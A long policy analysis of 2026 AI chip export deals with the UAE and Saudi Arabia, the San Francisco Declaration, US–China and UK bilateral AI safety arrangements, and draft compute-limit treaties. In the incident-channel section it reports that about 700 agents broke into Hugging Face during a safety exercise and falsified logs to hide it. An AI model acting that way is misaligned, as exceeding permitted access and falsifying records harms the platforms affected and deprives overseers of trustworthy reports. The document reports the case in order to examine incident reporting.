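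The exporter's hold over the buyer weakens when the buyer has another supplier or the exporter badly wants the sale. In May 2025 the US government tried to make the main alternative, Chinese chips, less attractive. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), it warned that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, anywhere in the world risked violating American export rules. The government is less able to reduce its own interest in selling. When it eased exports to the UAE in 2026, Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) noted the revenue opportunities for American technology companies.

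### From a worldwide rule to separate deals

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation. Chinese buyers could still get the chips through other countries. To address this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended the licence requirement to 43 countries a year later, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Exports to most of the Middle East then needed a licence.

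In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a much broader regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or *diffusion rule*. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the top one. Companies that ran data centres could apply for "validated" status, which came with access, security and other conditions. A company validated for a single country could receive chips only up to that country's limit, and one validated to operate globally faced limits on where it put its computing power. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* also lists a new control on advanced *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which allow anyone who has them to run a copy of the model.

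Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. American allies and AI companies objected that the rule would hurt competitiveness and innovation, and days before the deadline the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule. The older licence requirements remained, so the Gulf states still needed American permission, which the administration negotiated with one country at a time.

| | Diffusion rule (never enforced) | UAE since July 2026 | Saudi Arabia |
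|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Licence required worldwide, with exceptions | No licence for approved recipients | Licence required |
| Quantity | Limits by country | No published limit for approved recipients | 35,000 chips in the approval for Humain |
| Security and reporting | Specific conditions for validated data centres | No data-centre standard in the published rule | Unpublished |
| Model weights | Control on advanced weights | No separate control | No separate control |

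### The Abu Dhabi campus and the UAE's approved list

The largest project is in Abu Dhabi, where the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus during President Trump's visit in May 2025. Its first phase is a 1-gigawatt data centre called Stargate UAE, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the full campus could run about 2.5 million chips, six times as many as Humain expects to need.

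In a US–UAE cooperation framework of the same month, the UAE promised to match its AI projects at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) describes this promise as a condition of the chip approvals.

On 10 July 2026 BIS gave the UAE lasting favourable treatment in its regulations (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). UAE government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a licence, and so can eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The list of approved companies also includes two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or apply successfully to stay on the list. Everyone else in the UAE, including state-owned corporations,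 needs a licence or has to apply to join the list.

BIS considers an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", and the commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting two other senior officials. The published rule sets no standard for guarding a data centre or protecting model weights, and it does not require approved companies to report who uses their chips. These companies must still obey general US restrictions on certain users and uses, such as those connected with weapons.

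BIS has export control staff in the UAE and works with local authorities, who run the country's own export controls. No international agency takes part, whereas the IAEA does in Brazil and Argentina. BIS also expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all types of goods. That is a small number, but a single application can cover thousands of chips, and it lets officials ask where the chips are going and set conditions.

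The exemption for the most powerful chips was at first less secure than it looked. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), BIS changed the regulation only for a less powerful class. For the top class, it only said in the rule's introduction that it would not enforce the licence requirement against approved recipients. BIS could withdraw that statement more easily than it could amend the regulation, which left the United States with more leverage.

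### Saudi Arabia's licences

Saudi Arabia has no approved list of its own, and Humain depends on individual American approvals. Neither the security conditions for its 35,000 chips nor the arrangements for checking compliance appear to be public. In October 2026 Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia capacity, including 50 for an American customer it did not name.

The lack of detail has not deterred customers. Amit Jain, who runs the Californian video company Luma AI, told Semafor that the approvals had removed "the biggest uncertainty". Jain was not a neutral observer, because Humain had led a $900 million investment round in his company, but Luma planned to start using Saudi computing power within weeks.

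### Trusted partner or diversion risk

The American government presents the UAE deal as a way to give trusted users secure access to sensitive technology. BIS cites decades of military cooperation, the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and the country's commitment to preventing diversion, the unauthorised transfer of chips to others. A practical argument for the deal is that if Microsoft or Oracle runs a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the American government can punish the company at home for a breach. G42 also has an incentive to comply because its approval is about to expire.

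Sceptics can point out that the same government recently took a different view. According to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026), the UAE's export classification treated a close partner as a serious diversion risk until July. Some of the reasons BIS gave for the change have little to do with this risk. One was that the UAE has invested over $1 trillion in the United States, which does not show that chips delivered to Abu Dhabi will stay there.

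The procedure is also open to criticism. BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comment, as the law allowed. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process for approving more companies "undefined". BIS has already said it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati company, before seeing what they contain.

American officials have been more open about the terms for selling chips to China than about those for the UAE. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits exports of an eligible chip to China and Macau to 50% of the number sold for use in the United States. It also requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. One would expect stricter terms for China, a rival, than for the UAE, a partner. Publishing the UAE terms would have little downside and would let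 outsiders compare the two.

The critics' complaint about transparency is therefore well supported. Their claim about diversion is harder to assess because the licences and the results of any inspections are not public. This secrecy also makes it hard for the two governments to show that their safeguards work.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has also brought its partners together in Pax Silica ("silicon peace"), a group that aims to secure AI supply chains. It began with a summit in Washington in December 2025. The UAE and the Netherlands attended but did not sign the founding declaration, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The UAE joined early in 2026 and the European Union in June.

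On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Saudi Arabia was not among them. A News cited a *Financial Times* report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines *sensitive technologies* as the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage. *Critical infrastructure* includes ports, power supplies, communications networks and digital platforms. The American government now calls AI "super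 intelligence", but under a footnote, other signatories may read the term as "artificial intelligence".

The State Department's announcement proposes five working groups, on "pro-innovation" policy, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains, and AI security and resilience. None has the testing or release of models as its stated subject.

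The declaration is not legally binding. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco*, an Italian analysis, calls it a political understanding that assigns no money or production capacity. The wording supports this reading, because the signatories call themselves "participants" and declare a common understanding without accepting specific duties. The declaration could still affect policy. According to Key4biz, Brussels had reservations about its vague definitions and its effect on the EU's freedom to regulate. A working group on "pro-innovation" policy could well be used to press for lighter safety rules, although nothing published so far shows that it has been.

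China responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI (VOA, 2026). The State Department had said at the launch of Pax Silica that it did not mean to isolate any country. The declaration came days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI, so the United States was building a supply chain without China while talking to it about shared dangers.

### The November 2026 rules

The declaration gave its signatories little protection from new American controls. On 16 November, one day after the ceremony, BIS released a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, one of the ten signatories, as well as to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that designers of advanced chips in Israel, another signatory, face immediate disruption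 unless BIS has already approved them.

Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt from the new licence requirement for the five countries only if the exporter files monthly reports. The reports must identify the parties and their ultimate owners, the destination, the product, the quantity and the computing power. The UAE rule has no similar reporting requirement for its approved companies.

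The more important change restricts remote access. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent time on one in another country. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

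TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 TPP. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a company that stays below the threshold cannot realistically train a model with that much compute there.

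The rule counts data centres together if their networks let them operate as one, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting the work between them. It also covers a customer from another country who trains a model for a Chinese company. Suppliers must obtain evidence of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the company files a report.

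The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February to obtain a licence. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements as contestable.

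Reports about Nvidia had made the risk of diversion hard to ignore. The company's co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA. Hancock (2026) warned in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that the trouble could also complicate the Gulf states' plans, which relied heavily on Nvidia's chips.

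The remote-access rule applies in the Gulf too. BIS had said in July that its restrictions on users and uses still apply to companies on the UAE's approved list, and the new control is one of those restrictions. If G42 wanted to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its supplier would need a licence to send G42 the chips, even though G42 can normally receive them without one.

The same rule formally repealed the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights and the validated programme for data centres. The repeal mostly confirmed existing practice, but it removed published conditions that a later administration might have revived.

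### Secure chips and safe models

All these measures protect chips, and to a lesser extent models, from theft or unauthorised use, but they do not address whether a model is safe. An approved American company could use a data centre in Abu Dhabi with armed guards, screening of every customer and no lost chips to train a model that helps people make biological weapons. The company would have complied with the export rules as long as it had no forbidden user or purpose in mind. A developer could also test a model thoroughly and then have its weights stolen because the building was poorly protected.

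Good security still helps preserve safety work, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer added. Governments could also use customer checks to learn who is training very large models. At present, the American rules use these checks to find Chinese companies, not developers who skip safety tests.

The San Francisco Declaration comes slightly closer to addressing model safety because its definition of sensitive technologies also covers those whose "misuse" could pose significant risks to economic and national security. A model is software, so a working group could argue that testing models for dangerous abilities falls within this definition. But the declaration does not require any tests, and a signatory could limit the work to smuggling and sabotage without contradicting it.

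### Whether the deals lowered a common standard

If the deals lowered any standard, the most likely one is the diffusion rule, which would have put most of the world under one set of published terms. On paper, the UAE's approved recipients have more freedom than those terms would have given them. The same comparison is impossible for Saudi Arabia without the licence conditions.

But the diffusion rule was never a shared minimum standard, because one government wrote and withdrew it, and several allies had opposed it. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had not promised other states that they would refuse chips offered on easier terms. The July rule relaxed an American standard, since companies such as G42 had previously needed licences, but the United States was free to change its own law.

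No shared safety standard for AI models legally applied to the compute deals. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is not in force, and neither Gulf state has signed it. The deals therefore differ from Canada's plastics arrangement, which was made where a common standard existed.

The deals could still weaken shared standards politically, because the United States has traded access to chips for investment and protection against diversion to China, not for model testing. It retains some leverage, since G42's approval is temporary and Humain still needs many more chips. Nothing published in either deal prevents a party from testing its models, so the Gulf states could join a convention that required tests without first renegotiating their access to chips.

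## Bilateral AI safety arrangements: the US–China dialogue and the UK's partnerships

The compute deals govern who may have advanced chips, while other bilateral documents from 2026 address the risks of AI itself, including through provisions on accidents, military use and the testing of powerful models. The United States and China agreed on the most closely watched one during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. The United Kingdom reached less publicised but more detailed understandings with Canada in October and Norway in November.

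### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments each published an account of the September agreement. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the Chinese one contains the same two commitments in nearly the same words.

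The visible disagreement was over what to call the technology. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed on "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording, and its own text still refers to AI. The difference could matter if the two governments write detailed rules, because many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A duty to report "super intelligence incidents" might seem to exclude an ordinary program that shuts down a hospital.

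Neither account defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A government may not know that a company's AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) has broken into a foreign network, because the company may not have noticed or may prefer to keep quiet. This limits the comparison some people have drawn between the channel and the Cold War "red telephone" linking Washington and Moscow, since a government knows when it has launched a missile.

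For this reason, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for passing a report to the other side, and would probably need technical staff to handle it.

The experts interviewed by VOA expected different thresholds for reporting. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Suppose agents built by a Chinese company enter 200 American websites in a month, and one of these intrusions disables a hospital. This would lead to 200 reports under Triolo's threshold but only one under Chan's. The lower threshold could make the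 urgent report hard to spot among trivial ones, but the higher one would give no warning before the hospital was disabled.

The channel would be most useful after an accident that looked like an attack. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If the agents had entered a Chinese government network, Beijing might have blamed the American government. A quick message from Washington could have helped prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. The channel would help less with deliberate attacks, since a state that carried one out would have little reason to report it honestly.

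The arrangement does not lower any common safety standard in law, because no treaty on AI accidents binds both countries. The published wording does not make the channel exclusive, so the United States could warn China and other countries about the same incident. The practical danger is that it would warn only China. If a flaw in a widely used model affected hospitals everywhere and only those two governments learned of it, hospitals in other countries would be exposed for longer than necessary.

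### "Minimum guardrails" and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but also said that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he later referred to "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

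The Chinese account is less specific about any agreement. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign ministry reported Trump's call for cooperation but mentioned no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The White House had not released an account when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* (2026) appeared, so the American version rests mainly on interviews and remarks to the press.

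The "minimum guardrails" therefore do not yet set a minimum standard. They have no content, so a developer cannot fall short of them, and another government cannot join them or complain about a breach.

The statement on military decisions is more specific, but it too comes from one side. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of the rule: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

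These versions have different consequences. Suppose a general approves an operation, and an AI system then chooses and attacks 300 targets without further approval. The general's order satisfies the second version, but the first appears to require a person to take part in all 300 decisions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news analysis, raises the same problem and adds that China's account of the meeting does not mention limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

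In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on a narrower principle, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version extends the idea to conventional operations, which armies conduct far more often and at a speed that makes waiting for human approval a disadvantage. It would be a significant commitment if China confirmed it and the two governments defined "major".

| | American account | Chinese account | Position in early December |
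|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November | No separate session reported |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it | No report of it operating |
| Guardrails | "Minimum" guardrails, not defined | Coordination on safety risks | No published rules |
| Military decisions | Human involvement, in two versions | AI under human control, with no military limit mentioned | No definition or monitoring |

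The presidents' own conversation may have counted as the November exchange. The Korea Times suggested in September that the White House was referring to their meeting. If so, the dialogue has taken place, but not in a form that would let specialists compare incidents and methods.

Military contacts have gone further. By early December, the two countries' defence officials had held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington and another on maritime safety in Shanghai, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But a planned memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about it.

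A delay of ten weeks doesn't show that the AI channel has failed. The two presidents agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, and it first met, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the AI channel takes as long, it will start work around March 2027. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could name the officials responsible sooner.

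### The UK's documents with Canada and Norway

The British documents have less political weight but more practical content. The UK and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the government bodies that study advanced models, will regularly exchange findings about what models can do, what risks they pose and how to evaluate them. The two governments will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but this does not commit them to testing any model together.

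Where appropriate, sensitive reports will go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This protects dangerous details but also determines who receives them. If British testers found that a model could help someone design a pathogen, they could alert Canada through an established secret channel but would need another route to alert Norway, which is not a member.

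The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 November, covers more subjects, including possible cooperation on computing infrastructure, defence, industrial policy and international governance. On safety, the UK institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice in security, testing and evaluation, with help from both countries' cybersecurity agencies. Ministers committed only to explore these areas.

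According to its final paragraph, the statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law and does not affect either state's obligations under other international agreements. This wording is not limited to agreements already in force, so it should also protect obligations under a later AI treaty. The published announcement of the UK–Canada partnership has no such paragraph and does not specify the partnership's legal force. It appears to be a statement of policy, since it describes what the governments will prioritise and contains no provisions on entry into force or disputes.

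All three states have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is not yet in force. If they ratify it, its clause on earlier agreements should let both partnerships continue. The clause covers informal relations as well as treaties, and exchanging test methods plainly doesn't conflict with the convention's purpose. The convention wouldn't cover the defence work or most pre-release testing anyway.

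Secrecy is the most likely cause of friction. A warning sent only through the Five Eyes could leave the convention's other parties uninformed, although the UK could share the warning with them and withhold the technical details.

### What happens if one state relies on another's tests

Neither British document obliges a government to accept a partner's test results. But the UK and Canada want interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate AI security practices, and recognising practices could lead them to accept each other's test results. A developer could then test a model in one country and release it in both.

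Recognizing another country's test results has advantages. Few specialists can test advanced models, and repeating the same test wastes their time. A small country might be unable to examine a model thoroughly by itself. The danger is that developers will choose whichever test is easier to pass.

Suppose country A's test catches 90% of dangerous models, country B's catches 60%, and their errors are independent. The number of dangerous models that reach the public depends heavily on the rule.

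| Rule for release in both countries | Dangerous models released, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The model must pass both tests | 4 |
| The model must pass A's test | 10 |
| The model must pass B's test | 40 |
| Passing either test is enough, and the developer may try both | 46 |

In this example, recognition without a limit on second attempts is worse than relying on the weaker test alone. Of 100 dangerous models, 10 pass in country A. The developers of the other 90 try again in country B, where 36 pass, bringing the total to 46. If all 100 were tested only in B, 40 would pass at the same rate. This form of recognition could therefore leave both countries less safe than B was before.

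It is optimistic to assume that the two tests are independent. If B uses a simplified version of A's test, it will probably miss everything that A misses and more. Requiring models to pass both tests would then let through 10 models instead of 4, and accepting a pass on either would let through 40. Two tests also take longer than one and can hold back harmless models, so requiring both may not be right for every product.

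The weaker test can spread even if no developer cheats. If B's test takes two weeks and A's takes eight, companies will send their models to B, and A's government will come under pressure to match B's speed. A's institute also loses experience when it tests fewer models.

A rule against developers shopping around for a favorable test result would remove the worst outcome. It could require developers to disclose every earlier test, and a failure in one country could block release in both until the two institutes had examined the problem together. The institutes also need to exchange the evidence behind a result, because a certificate shows only that the other institute was satisfied. The full record would show any gaps in its testing, such as never checking whether the model helps with cyberattacks.

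Before relying on each other's safety tests, governments could measure how well those tests detect dangerous abilities. An independent team could prepare 20 copies of a model with a hidden dangerous ability and mix them with harmless copies. If country A's institute found 18 of the 20 and country B's found 12, B could sensibly accept A's results without A accepting B's, though governments may find such unequal recognition awkward to state in a partnership document.

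Each country would still need to check local conditions. A safeguard that stops a model from giving dangerous advice in English might fail in Norwegian, and a developer may change the model after the test. The common test can cover cross-border dangers while each government keeps the right to test for these differences. If a convention required every party to assess risks, a government that relied on a partner's test would remain responsible if that test proved inadequate.

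### Do bilateral deals replace common rules or prepare for them?

*The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), by the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs, is the best-known argument that powerful states benefit when international law consists of many narrow agreements. In a broad negotiation, weaker states can form coalitions and trade their support on one issue for concessions on another. Narrow agreements deny them that chance, and a powerful state can move to another forum if weaker states gain influence in one. Overlapping agreements are also hard to combine later, and because the resulting disorder looks accidental, nobody has to take responsibility for it.

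At the APEC summit, Trump seemed to favor bilateral talks on AI over global regulation. On the day he met Xi, he told the leaders there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine, citing Fox News. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also reported the rejection. Yet he was willing to discuss guardrails with China. A small country with no AI industry would have a vote on a UN convention but cannot take part in a meeting between Trump and Xi, even though a badly controlled model could damage its hospitals too.

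The speech is still weak evidence of a strategy, because a president who simply dislikes regulating AI would probably be almost as likely to give it as one who uses bilateral deals to avoid common rules. Trump's statement to Fox News that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" fits a dislike of regulation quite well. The guardrails he discussed with Xi also have no content so far, so they can hardly have substituted for a treaty.

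For Canada and Norway at least, bilateral work does not seem to have replaced support for common rules. Norway co-led the September declaration on binding oversight of frontier models before signing its statement with the UK. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models launched at the UN three weeks before his government renewed its partnership. Xi also called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July, according to EconoTimes, although China is one of the two states with the most power to avoid them. He may mean it, or he may find it easy to ask for rules that the United States will block.

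Others counter that small agreements build the trust and methods a wider treaty needs. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* valued the May summit in Beijing for starting to build institutions that address mutual vulnerabilities.

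If American and Chinese specialists spent a year reporting AI accidents to each other, they would learn which reports were useful and how quickly a company could supply them. A convention could then adopt their tested definition of a reportable incident instead of negotiating a new one among 190 states. Similarly, Argentina and Brazil's joint nuclear inspections helped them join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

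The record of US–China talks on AI is less encouraging. Fudan University traces the intergovernmental dialogue to a presidential meeting in San Francisco in November 2023. The nuclear statement followed a year later, but The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that little further cooperation came of it. McGuire himself thought the limited September results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

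### Talking without binding commitments

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes the talks but argues that the United States should not sign any agreement that constrains its AI development. It bases this on two treaties under which, it says, the states that kept their commitments lost ground to one that did not. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and by the time Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, the powers that kept to the treaty had planned their navies around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built an enormous weapons programme.

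The biological weapons example is a good warning against promises that nobody can check. It is less convincing evidence that the treaty itself disadvantaged the United States, which had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. R Street acknowledges that the naval treaty appeared to work for about a decade, and ten years of restraint in AI might be worth having even if the agreement later collapsed.

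R Street also argues that AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage. This is largely right for a model's abilities, because a test can miss a dangerous skill and nobody can infer one from the model's size. Computing power is easier to measure, and the American export rules of November already count it in data centres. The objection therefore supports limiting binding commitments to things that inspectors can verify, but not rejecting all such commitments.

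So far, the two governments have done roughly what R Street recommends. They have agreed to a dialogue, a crisis channel and a general statement on military AI, none of which appears to be legally binding. People who see small agreements as preparation for larger ones would support the same steps this year but disagree with R Street about what should follow. The two sides might compromise on a duty to report accidents to the other government, since reporting doesn't stop a company from building a better model.

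### Evidence that would separate these views

If governments use bilateral deals to avoid common rules, they should become less willing to negotiate multilaterally after signing them. Comparing each government's votes and proposals before and after a deal would help test this, particularly if the government had supported common rules beforehand. The United States is a poor test case because it opposed global governance of AI before it agreed to the channel with China. Terms that exclude other countries would be stronger evidence, because a promise to share incident reports only with each other, or to oppose a UN reporting duty, would be hard to explain as preparation for a treaty.

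If the bilateral deals are preparation for multilateral standards, other countries should eventually adopt what they produce. The UK and Canada could publish their test methods and invite other institutes to use them. The UK will chair the G20 in 2027 and has promised to put AI at the centre of its presidency, so it could propose the standards it develops with Canada there. The US and China could publish a definition of an incident that third countries could adopt. It should be clear by the end of 2027 whether any of this has happened, although success would not prove that the bilateral stage was necessary.

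The case against binding commitments would be stronger if the two governments reported serious incidents promptly without a legal duty to do so, or if trials showed that inspectors could not detect violations of a proposed limit. It would be weaker if a government concealed an accident because it had only promised to talk. Outsiders may never learn of such a case unless a company, a victim or an independent investigator discloses it, so a lack of reports could mean that nothing serious happened or that nobody used the channel.

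## Designing a bilateral compute agreement that cannot go below the common floor

A compute agreement is easier to hold to a common minimum than a general promise to build safe models, because inspectors can count computing power. No treaty sets such a minimum yet, but researchers have drafted treaties that would. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI argues that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods.

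### Two draft treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft agreement bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs need no approval. Developers may use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. These limits are very strict, since by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft sets them low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

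Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council would decide policy by consensus, with the United States and China as its only initial members. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the chip registers, coordinate inspections and propose new thresholds. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

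*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more permissive treaty. Developers could exceed its compute threshold under strict oversight. Auditors would examine their models, information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The summary of the treaty gives no figure for the threshold, but in the earlier proposals the paper reviews, the first threshold ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. States would have to revise the treaty's threshold periodically, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute.

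The draft by Scher and colleagues has no article on side agreements, and the summary by Scholefield and colleagues does not mention them. The draft's closest rules cover chip transfers. A party must give 14 days' notice of a planned transfer and get approval from the Technical Body, which normally approves transfers between parties and refuses those involving non-parties. In a post about states outside the agreement, MIRI recognises that a party might secretly work with a non-party, for instance by moving research there. The draft tries to prevent this by forbidding parties to fund, host or otherwise assist prohibited research.

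### What two powerful states could change

Two ordinary parties probably could not raise the limit between themselves. The draft treats superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every party, so the limit is interdependent. Even without a no-derogation clause, an exemption for two states would fail Article 41's test of compatibility with the treaty's purpose.

The United States and China could loosen the limits without a side agreement. As the Council's only members, they could amend the treaty for everyone, while the other parties could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure. It does when only one of the two countries wants looser limits, but not when both do, and both have companies that would like to train larger models. A party that objected could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender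 its large chip clusters or disable them permanently.

Exceptions are another way to loosen the limits. The Technical Body may authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and either Council member may veto its decision. The two governments could privately promise not to veto each other's requests. This would remove one of the main checks on exceptions without changing the treaty's text.

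### What inspectors can establish

A *chip register* lists where chips are. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a declared facility. Each party has 120 days to register the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of these chips, and must update the register at least every 90 days. A register cannot show what a chip is doing, and it omits undeclared chips.

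New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for AI agreements. They point out that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

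Inspectors can confirm how many chips a site holds, monitor it with cameras, or rerun part of a declared job to check it against the operator's report, but they first need to know where the site is. Satellites can reliably detect data centres with at least about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts. Smaller data centres are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. If a state hides a data centre, outsiders may not find it even if it is above that size.

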